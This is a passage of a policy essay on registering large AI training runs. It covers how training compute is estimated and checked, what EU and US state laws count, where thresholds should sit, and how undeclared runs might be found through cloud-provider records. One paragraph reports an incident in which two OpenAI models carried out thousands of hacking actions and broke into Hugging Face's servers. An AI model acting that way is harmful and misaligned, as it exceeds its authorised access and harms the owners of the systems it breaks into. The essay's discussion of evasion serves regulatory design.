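For each token, the chips run the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The count includes only active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for that token. Many large models consist of specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters might have 200 billion active ones.

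Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If the company used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, for 35 days (3,024,000 seconds), the result is almost the same:

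20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,024,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods also agree fairly well for real models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work it cites put the largest difference at a factor of about two.

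The model-based method can be used before training starts and can separate one phase of training from another, but it requires details that companies guard closely, such as the size of the training data. The hardware-based method reveals fewer of these details and captures everything the chips did, whatever the training technique. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation, although they want companies to report both estimates.

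### Checking a declared figure

When the two estimates agree, the declared figure is more credible, because a company that wanted to understate its compute would have to alter both sets of records consistently. If the company in the example declared 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP but its chip records implied 7 × 10^25, a regulator would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The chips may have been running unrelated experiments, or the company may have left out a phase of training.

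Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That is far too lenient near a threshold, since this company could get below the EU's 10^25 FLOP by understating its compute by a factor of 2.4. Asking for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds a factor of two would make more sense, because honest estimates rarely differ by more.

The hardware estimate can match the estimate from parameters and tokens without confirming it. A common way to measure utilisation is to multiply the tokens processed per second by 6 × parameters, then divide by the chips' combined peak speed. If a company puts that figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens, which is the other estimate. For an independent check, the hardware figures have to come from records that do not depend on the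 model, such as the chips' own activity logs.

A dishonest company could also falsify both sets of records. If it claimed 80 billion parameters and 8,000 chips, and changed nothing else in the example, both formulas would give just under 10^25 FLOP. An examiner with access to the finished model could expose the false parameter count by counting the parameters. Training tokens can't be counted from the model in the same way, so a lie about their number would be harder to detect.

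A regulator therefore needs evidence from outside the company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that firms renting out computing power estimate how much each customer uses, a technique it calls "compute accounting". A customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any single run. Someone who rented 3,000 of the chips in the example for 35 days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP on them even at full speed. A bill for 20,000 chips over the same period gives a limit of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That limit is too high to confirm the company's figure, but the bill would contradict a claim to have used only 8,000 chips.

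Rental records are less useful when a developer owns its data centres or splits its work between several suppliers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so an EU regulator would often depend on other governments or voluntary cooperation.

Electricity use is another check. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 20,000 chips use about 24 gigawatt-hours in 35 days, and 8,000 chips use about 9. Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this is weaker evidence because better training data can have the same effect.

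The EU asks for less than its outside experts recommended. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lets companies use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. As examples, the guidelines estimate the compute of eight models, using only one method for each. The 30% margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it leaves some doubt near the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.04 × 10^25. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

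### What counts towards the total

The example so far covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. If this post-training takes 40% as much compute as the first phase, the total becomes:

2.4 × 10^25 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

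The actual share of compute used for post-training varies widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of post-training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, went to post-training. They say they would probably not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

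California and New York define a frontier model in the same words. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025) and New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, the computing power counted includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training could push a model over the threshold. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is below the states' threshold of 10^26, but post-training that added 40% would bring it to 1.12 × 10^26.

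The EU's rules are much more detailed:

| Activity | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | counts | counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | counts, unless the data are public | not mentioned |
| Training another model whose outputs the new model learns from | does not count | not mentioned |
| Training an earlier model that the developer builds on | counts | counts |
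| Failed experiments | do not count | not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | every operation counts equally | no adjustment for precision |

Reinforcement learning is harder to count than pre-training because the model also uses compute to produce the attempts it learns from. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include producing the attempts, but it excludes the training of any separate model that scores them.

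Synthetic data are training data that another AI model has generated. Suppose that 5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in the example were synthetic, and that the company kept only the best tenth of what it generated. A model with 200 billion active parameters would have had to produce 50 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly as much compute as all of pre-training. Under the EU guidelines, all of it counts, including the compute used to generate the nine-tenths of the data that was discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible, in which case none of it does. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data, partly because nobody can reliably tell which model produced a given dataset. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

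The biggest disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that companies should count everything they spend on a project, including the teacher's training. Otherwise, a company can make a capable model look very cheap. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1.

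The Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version excludes it. New York's 2026 amendments likewise removed the provision on distillation from its law, along with a threshold based on cost, according to Cooley. Casper and colleagues had recommended separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a company that keeps one figure low often has to raise the other. For example, human-written data are expensive but require no compute.

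The loophole matters less for a register of runs than for one of models, because the teacher's training run would have its own entry even if the company never released the teacher. Counting that run again for every student would add little information and would greatly inflate the total for a company that trained five small models from one large one. Linking each student's entry to the teacher's would be enough.

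The rules differ on how to count compute when a developer builds on an existing model. The EU includes the training behind any existing parameters that a developer reuses. The state laws also include the original run, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that lightly adjusts another company's very large model would therefore probably not qualify. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning such a model, according to the California State Assembly.

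If a company abandons a run and starts from scratch, the EU rules let it leave the failed attempt out of the count. If it restarts from parameters saved halfway through, the first half counts because the final model contains that work. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded work because developers could hide a large part of a project that way. This would matter less with a register of runs, since a large run would need an entry whether or not it succeeded.

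Low-precision arithmetic stores each number with fewer digits. Halving the precision typically doubles a chip's speed, so the hardware formula needs the chip's peak speed at the precision used. The EU counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is sensible because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. Erben and colleagues endorse this rule but make an exception for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions. Based on the energy saved, they suggest replacing the 6 in the model-based formula with as little as 0.16. This would reduce the example from 2.4 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, although the chips would still perform a vast number of additions.

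Researchers also disagree about whether computing power used for safety work should count. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies have no reason to do less of them. The EU exempts testing but has no general exemption for safety training. Erben and colleagues warn against one because safety techniques often improve a model's abilities too. The case against an exemption seems stronger, since it would invite disputes over probably small amounts of compute.

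### When a developer knows that it will cross a threshold

The start of the EU's two-week notice period can depend on when a company knows that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues set out how this knowledge develops:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | the most compute it could use |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | the rough number of parameters and amount of data |
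| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | a fairly reliable estimate of compute |
| Committing chips to the run | days to 2 weeks before | the final plan |
| End of training | usually 2 to 6 months after the start | the actual total |

They recommend that a company notify when it commits chips to the run, because by then the estimate is good and the company has not yet used most of the compute. Elsewhere they say this can happen as early as three or four weeks before training. A company that committed its chips a week before training and took the full two weeks to notify would do so on about the seventh day of the run. In the 35-day example, the model would cross 10^25 FLOP about a week later.

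At that stage the company can report its chips, expected utilisation and planned training time, which are the inputs to the hardware formula, but it can say little about what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest two further reports, one when training ends and one when the model is final.

This timetable depends on a run having a clear beginning. Some companies may come to update a model continuously, so that its compute accumulates over months or years without a single decision to start. The study suggests notice would then be due when a company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

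### Why a DNA profile is easier to standardise

UK laboratories examine the same areas of DNA for every person on the database, so nobody has to decide what to measure in each case. A second accredited laboratory can test the same swab while it still exists, or the police can sometimes take another, and the results should be the same pairs of numbers.

The training compute in the example could accurately be reported as 2.4, 3.4 or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether the rules include post-training and synthetic data. Repeating the measurement is also much harder. At the prices Erben and colleagues cite, running the first phase again would cost about $17 million, and it would show what such a run requires, not what the company actually did. An examiner might repeat a few hours of training from a saved copy of the model and compare the results, but they would match only approximately because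 large training runs are not perfectly repeatable.

A standard for compute would first need one set of rules for what to count, and the EU and the American states have different rules. Agreeing on one set could take years. In the meantime, companies could report the components to a register instead of just the total. Casper and colleagues propose a similar itemised report, in which the company describes each activity, shows how it calculated the compute, and justifies any estimate or exclusion. The DNA database stores pairs of numbers that officials can compare in different ways later. An entry that lists the compute for pre-training, post-training, synthetic data and teacher models separately would be similarly flexible, because each regulator could add up the items its own law includes.

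Itemised entries would also remain usable when the accounting rules change. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit these rules as often as every three or six months. If the register held only totals, those calculated under old and new rules could not be compared.

Companies would have to keep chip logs, rental bills, electricity records and saved copies of the model as evidence for each item. Assessors would need proficiency tests, as DNA laboratories do. A compute regulator could send several assessors the same records from a run whose total computing power is known and see whether they reached the same answer.

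California may take a small step towards such a standard. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

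## Could the duty to register be widened in stages?

Legislators could widen a duty to register training runs by lowering one number, the compute threshold that defines which runs are covered. They would also have to keep adjusting it, because a fixed threshold covers different companies and models each year.

### Two simple triggers

"Recordable offence" and "a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" are both legal categories that are simple to apply but crude. A police officer can tell whether an offence is recordable without guessing whether the suspect will offend again, and a company can tell roughly whether a run will pass 10^26 FLOP without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. But recordable offences range from murder to drink-driving, the offence that put Fergus Gaughran on the DNA database.

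After 1994, Parliament widened the DNA database mostly by letting the police take DNA on arrest, instead of waiting for a charge, and keep it after an acquittal. It did little to extend the list of "recordable" offences. A register of training runs could grow in the same way. Legislators could keep the compute threshold but move the duty to register from a model's release to the start of training, let more agencies use the entries, or bring in companies that train nothing themselves. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the US think tank CSIS. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers.

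In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this may require more legislation. But according to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill replaced a power to adjust the law's scope with yearly recommendations to the Legislature. This makes widening slower, because every change to the threshold needs a new vote, as every extension of the DNA database did.

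### The case for compute as a first filter

The fullest legal defence of compute thresholds is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. Compute is essential for training, developers can quantify it, and large amounts cost enough that a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies. Compute also tracks a model's ability to some extent, because prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows along with the model and its data.

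Practical abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, since a model that gets nine digits out of ten right still scores zero. But according to the article, all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as when a self-driving car either crashes or does not.

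The jumps in capability are an argument for basing the register's threshold on size. If tests on smaller models cannot reliably show what a larger one will do, a government has a reason to want notice of the larger one before anyone can test it.

The article treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and says it needs a mechanism for updating. Such a filter suits a register better than a licensing scheme. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to complete some paperwork under a register, but might have to wait for permission under a licensing scheme. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error.

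### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This is strong evidence against the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. A register of runs with that threshold would have missed the training runs for most of those models, although a register of developers would still list Anthropic if even one of its models exceeded the threshold.

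The disclosure supports Anthropic's case for a lower threshold. But Anthropic is also admitting that existing rules miss most of its own models, which it has little obvious reason to invent. The disclosure also fits an earlier statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted from a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Some of those later models evidently still used less than 10^26 FLOP, although they were far more capable than Sonnet 3.7.

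Better methods can explain this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which estimates that improved algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP at first would need only a tenth as much after 30 months:

10^26 ÷ 2^(30/9) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Running costs have also been falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On a PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell in under 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. These figures measure the cost of using models, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition, so they are only indirect evidence about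 training. But models that are cheap to run are often small, and small models usually take less compute to train.

California's government reached a similar conclusion in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to McCandlish, the report found that the 10^26 threshold had left some incidents outside SB 53. The report calls for required safety standards, compulsory independent oversight, shutdown protocols and more openness about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

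Some gaps have causes other than the compute threshold. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in five days and broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to a Politico article quoted by the California State Assembly. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

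That threshold may have been based on harm rather than FLOP. The Legislature had also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and a break-in that injures nobody could fall outside such a definition however large the model is. If so, lowering the compute threshold tenfold would not have brought the Hugging Face incident under the law, and legislators would have had to change the definition of an incident instead.

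### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, the same threshold the EU uses. The main argument for 10^25 over 10^26, based on McCandlish's disclosure, is that the higher threshold misses models that are at the frontier by any practical standard.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The outlet's own summary says the bill reaches start-ups "far below that scale", which is misleading because a company that stays below 10^25 FLOP would not be training what the bill calls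 a frontier model. Sacks's own objection was that the bill would come to cover more companies over time.

Sacks is probably right about the direction. At the prices Erben and colleagues used in their estimates, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Many start-ups can already raise $7 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the 10^25 run would cost about $1.25 million after five years, and many ordinary software companies could afford it.

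Raising the threshold to keep them out would not work for long either. If the compute used to train frontier systems keeps doubling about every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is therefore partly about how soon legislators will have to debate the threshold again.

The two sides also seem to disagree about the purpose of the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2031 can do everything the best model of 2026 could do. If the government is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the 2031 model is as dangerous as the 2026 one (unless defences have improved), and the threshold should fall as methods get better. If the government mainly wants early notice of abilities nobody has seen before, the 2031 model is no longer of interest and the threshold should rise. *Domestic frontier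 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes the second view, while SB 53's finding about models behind the frontier fits the first.

The second view has some merit even if the danger is absolute. When a few large companies reach a new ability first, society has some time to prepare defences before everyone else can afford it. But this only helps if somebody uses that time, and the gap between the first developer and the hundredth may be short.

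For a register alone, the lower threshold looks better. Sacks was objecting to a whole safety bill, and a short notice costs much less than a safety framework or an audit. If an engineer and a lawyer together spent $20,000 worth of time on a filing, that would be about 0.3% of the cost of a $7 million run. Sacks's supporters could reply that registering makes a company an easy target for more expensive duties later. The DNA database gives them good grounds for this worry, and the best answer is to set separate thresholds for registration and for the heavier duties.

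### Why a fixed line drifts

Parliament voted to widen the categories of people on the DNA database. If it had done nothing after 1994, the rules would have gone on covering roughly the same sorts of people, because the UK population changed slowly and an arrest for burglary in 2004 meant much the same as one in 1996. Some growth was automatic, since any new offence that carries a prison sentence becomes recordable, but Parliament still had to create the offence.

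A compute threshold is not stable in this way. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP and $70 million to train. After 30 months, if methods improve at the rate above and computing prices halve every two years, another company could match its abilities with 10^25 FLOP and about $3 million. After five years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and the training run would fall below thresholds at both 10^25 and 10^26. Over the same period, more and more companies would cross both thresholds with models far less capable than the best available.

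A register with a fixed threshold would therefore grow longer while becoming less likely to include every model with a given dangerous ability. That growth might look like success. Similarly, officials counted the profiles in the DNA database but had much less to say about which ones had helped to solve a crime.

Parliament's approach of widening the law in occasional steps would not suit a register of AI training runs. Legislators might need to lower the registration threshold for models with dangerous abilities and raise it for routine ones in the same year. A legislature that amends the law every six or seven years would always be responding to conditions that had already changed.

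### Other triggers

Compute is one of several possible triggers, and most of the bills combine it with another. California added a revenue test to SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. A proposed ballot measure in the state, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses many more measures of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in yearly AI research spending or AI revenue, 500 AI employees, and 10^26 FLOP or whatever figure a new commission sets instead.

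| Trigger | When officials can apply it | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before a run, from an estimate | gives early notice | capable models from efficient methods |
| Revenue | after a company closes its accounts | spares start-ups | well-funded laboratories with little to sell |
| Research spending | during or after the year | includes those laboratories | capable models that cost little |
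| Capability | after training and testing | comes closest to the actual danger | runs in progress, and abilities nobody tested for |
| Automated research | once the company uses AI this way | covers models kept for internal use | dangerous models that do no AI research |
| Rank among developers | whenever officials draw up a ranking | keeps up with the frontier | dangerous models from lower-ranked companies |

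Capability would be the best trigger for registration if anyone could measure it in time, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A company could also avoid registration by testing its models poorly. A capability test makes more sense as a second way onto the register, because a late record is better than none. If a finished model below the compute threshold turned out to match the dangerous abilities of models above it, its developer would have to file an entry within a few days.

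The ballot measure uses capability differently. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes what appears to be the same measure, under which the commission would register a company that does substantial AI work in California, meets the tests of scale and controls systems above a capability threshold that the commission defines. Requiring all of these would keep the register short, but it would leave out a small company with an exceptionally capable model.

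Existing laws have the same problem. New York's register has a compute test and a revenue test, and a company has to meet both, so the revenue test can only exclude more companies, not add any that the compute test misses. A first filter would be better if it joined the tests with "or", as McKernon and colleagues did in their registry proposal, and required very little from the companies it covers.

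Automated research has become a popular trigger because companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. RAISE Act 2.0 would require reports on it, but deciding what counts is difficult. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without a clear definition. A rougher definition could be enough for a register, because every company already on it could be asked to describe how much of its research AI does. But the term is still too vague to determine who has to register.

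The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would apply to the five fastest-moving AI laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, did not say which five. The laboratories would publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing their models' abilities. The bill would also cap the share of computing power they could devote to AI that improves itself.

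A threshold based on company rank never goes out of date as a FLOP threshold does. It also fully resolves Sacks's complaint, since a top-five rule can't cover most of Silicon Valley. But ranking the companies requires information about more than five of them, which a broad register with short entries could supply.

### Would company rights limit a register?

The proportionality argument in *S. and Marper* would probably not exempt a company from having to register its training runs. A company has no family ties or ethnic origin for its data to reveal, and because the register would cover every large run, an entry would not suggest that the company had done anything wrong.

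The European Court of Human Rights has given companies some protection under Article 8, which also covers homes and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it applied that protection to searches of business premises. But in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), it let tax officials demand a copy of all the data on a server shared by several companies, because the procedure had adequate safeguards. Requiring a company to report its training compute would be far less intrusive than requiring it to hand over a copy of a whole server.

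American companies cannot use the European Convention against their own government, and the US Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of compulsory corporate reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it held that an agency may require such reports if it has legal authority to do so, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

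Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A competitor that learned of a huge run in advance would know roughly when to expect a new product, and could infer a good deal about how the company builds its models from the number of parameters and training tokens. The closest American precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over the data that companies submit to register pesticides. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses the data. A company that submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure has a much weaker claim.

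A legislature can therefore settle most of this in advance by stating exactly what will stay secret. California's SB 53 already does this for incident reports. It exempts them from public records requests, and the state's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. Legal secrecy does not stop hackers, so the register should also hold as little as possible. It needs compute totals and dates but does not need a copy of the model.

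Companies could also argue that a compulsory report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. American courts are generally more willing to accept compulsory statements of fact than of opinion. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A FLOP count is about as factual as a disclosure can be, although people dispute what it should include. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to this challenge, so courts might uphold a bare register even if they rejected other parts of the same law.

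The burden on small firms is more a practical matter than one of rights. Some of the largest companies want stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can, so OpenAI's request is little evidence that a start-up could cope. A standard form that takes a few days would be manageable for nearly any company that can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but a yearly outside audit might not be.

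Some people connected with the companies have the rights that S and Marper relied on, at least in Europe. New York's form collects the names of contacts and of anyone who owns 5% of a private company. A European register that published such details, or kept them for decades after the person had left, could face a legitimate privacy complaint.

The criticisms in *S. and Marper* could also guide the design of a register, whether or not a company could enforce them. A register could avoid the blanket approach the court criticised by having fewer requirements for smaller runs, deleting commercially sensitive details after a few years, and letting a company appeal to someone outside the agency if it disputes that a run must be registered.

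### Review dates and limits

The case for putting review dates into the original law is unusually strong here, because legislators already know that the threshold will become wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that California still has to get right. It also describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait. Scheduled reviews reduce the harm from either mistake.

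California nearly had such a law. Under the Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds from 2027, and the original definition would have continued if the agency failed to act in time. The bill also set minimum costs, including $10 million for a model made by fine-tuning an existing one, which would have risen with inflation.

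A minimum cost of $10 million deals with Sacks's objection, because that sum buys more computing each year, so the computing threshold rises without a vote. But it makes the other problem worse, since a capable model that costs $3 million to train would never have to be registered. A minimum cost would be sensible for audits and other expensive duties, but registration should not have one.

Becker's bill goes further and would have California's Office of Emergency Services adjust its limits every quarter. That may be too frequent for a duty to register, since a company planning a run six months ahead should know which rules will apply. A yearly review, with a few months' notice of any change, seems a better compromise. The reviewers would need evidence about unregistered models as well as registered ones. They could test a sample of unregistered models each year and lower the threshold if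 any matched the dangerous abilities of registered ones.

An agency with the power to change the threshold could also widen the register more quietly than Parliament widened the DNA database, so the law should limit that power. For example, the law might let the agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, but require a vote for any new duty, new use of the entries or new class of company.

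An expiry date for the whole register is riskier. It would force Parliament to debate whether the register should exist, which it never did for the DNA database, but opponents could then end the register by delaying a vote. Applying expiry dates only to later extensions of the duty to register would avoid this. If the 2001 power to keep cleared people's DNA had been set to expire after five years, ministers would have had to defend it in Parliament in 2006, two years before the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

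## How would a register find training runs that nobody declared?

Whatever the threshold, a register of training runs would contain only what developers chose to file. The police rely much less on people's honesty, because they take suspects' DNA themselves and can compare it with crime-scene profiles. When a crime-scene profile matches nobody, they learn that the person they are looking for is not on the database.

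A register of training runs would need evidence of large runs from someone other than the developer. If that evidence pointed to a run with no entry in the register, officials would have a reason to ask questions. Several kinds of evidence exist, but all are harder to use than DNA. A burglary usually has a victim who calls the police, whereas a secret training run may harm nobody until long after it ends. A computer can also compare a DNA trace with a person's profile, but evidence of training comes as rental bills, sales records or electricity use, and an investigator has to work out whether it fits any entry.

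The nearest thing to a crime-scene trace is a finished model that appears on the market without an entry in the register. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores and use the estimate for spot checks. That might catch a company that sold a very capable model without registering it. To find models that companies keep for their own use, a regulator has to look for the chips or hear from the people who work with them.

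### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent chips from compute providers, which have records of what each developer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes making these providers intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. Banks verify who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit payments. Compute providers would verify who their largest customers are and keep records on them, and could cut off a developer that broke the rules.

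Providers' billing records already contain much of the data needed, and the hardware gives a good clue to the type of work. If a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network for several weeks, it was probably training a large model. Data traffic between the chips could make the classification more precise. A register doesn't require providers to know what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, which they currently can't see without access to the customer's code and data.

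Executive Order 14110 called for a limited version of this, in which American cloud providers would identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended adding domestic customers, since an American company could otherwise have trained such a model on rented chips without its provider reporting it.

The proposal would apply the same duties to developers that use their own chips in their own data centres. That closes the legal loophole, but the same company would then supply both the register entry and the records for checking it. Provider reporting is therefore most useful for checking developers that rent computing power from a provider with no stake in their success.

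### A run split across three providers

Take the earlier example of a run on 20,000 chips for 35 days, with a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the law requires providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wants to avoid notice divides the run equally among three providers:

(2.4 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Each provider has a large customer that is still below the reporting line, so none of them reports anything.

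Training one model in three places at once is awkward, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates and the connections between data centres are slower than those inside them. But the developer could use the providers one after another. It could rent 20,000 chips from the first for about 12 days, save the model's parameters, copy them to the next provider and continue training there. Each provider's share would still be 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

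A regulator could make this harder just by changing what triggers a report. It could count the computation the rented chips could have done at full speed, or lower the reporting threshold tenfold.

| A provider reports a customer when | Each provider's figure in the example | Equal shares needed to avoid every report |
|---|---|---|
| its estimated use exceeds 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 | 3 |
| its chips could have exceeded 10^25 FLOP at full speed | 2 × 10^25 | 7 |
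| its estimated use exceeds 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 | 25 |

Very few developers could arrange a run across 25 providers. But the lower line produces far more reports, and somebody has to add them up because no single report would show that a run had passed the threshold.

Under pooled reporting, the providers would send their figures to one office. In the example, the office would receive three reports of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each for the same customer, calculate a total of 2.4 × 10^25, and look for an entry in the register. It would also need to know the dates and the type of work, because a company that had used the chips to answer its users' questions during those weeks could have the same total. And it would have to recognise that the reports concerned one customer, which might have rented the chips through three subsidiaries. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could collect details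 of a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners. New York's register might help here because it lists each developer's business names and main owners.

Pooling would put customers' privacy at risk. At the prices used earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so the pool would include drug companies, film studios and others that will never train a frontier model. Anyone who broke into it could find out which start-up had just tripled its computing budget. Adapting Jeffreys's proposal for the DNA database, a trusted third party could hold the customers' names in encrypted form. It would reveal a name to the regulator only when that customer's total exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the register had no matching entry, so the regulator would learn nothing about most customers.

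American export law already requires some adding up of computing power, for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 750 chips like those in the example.

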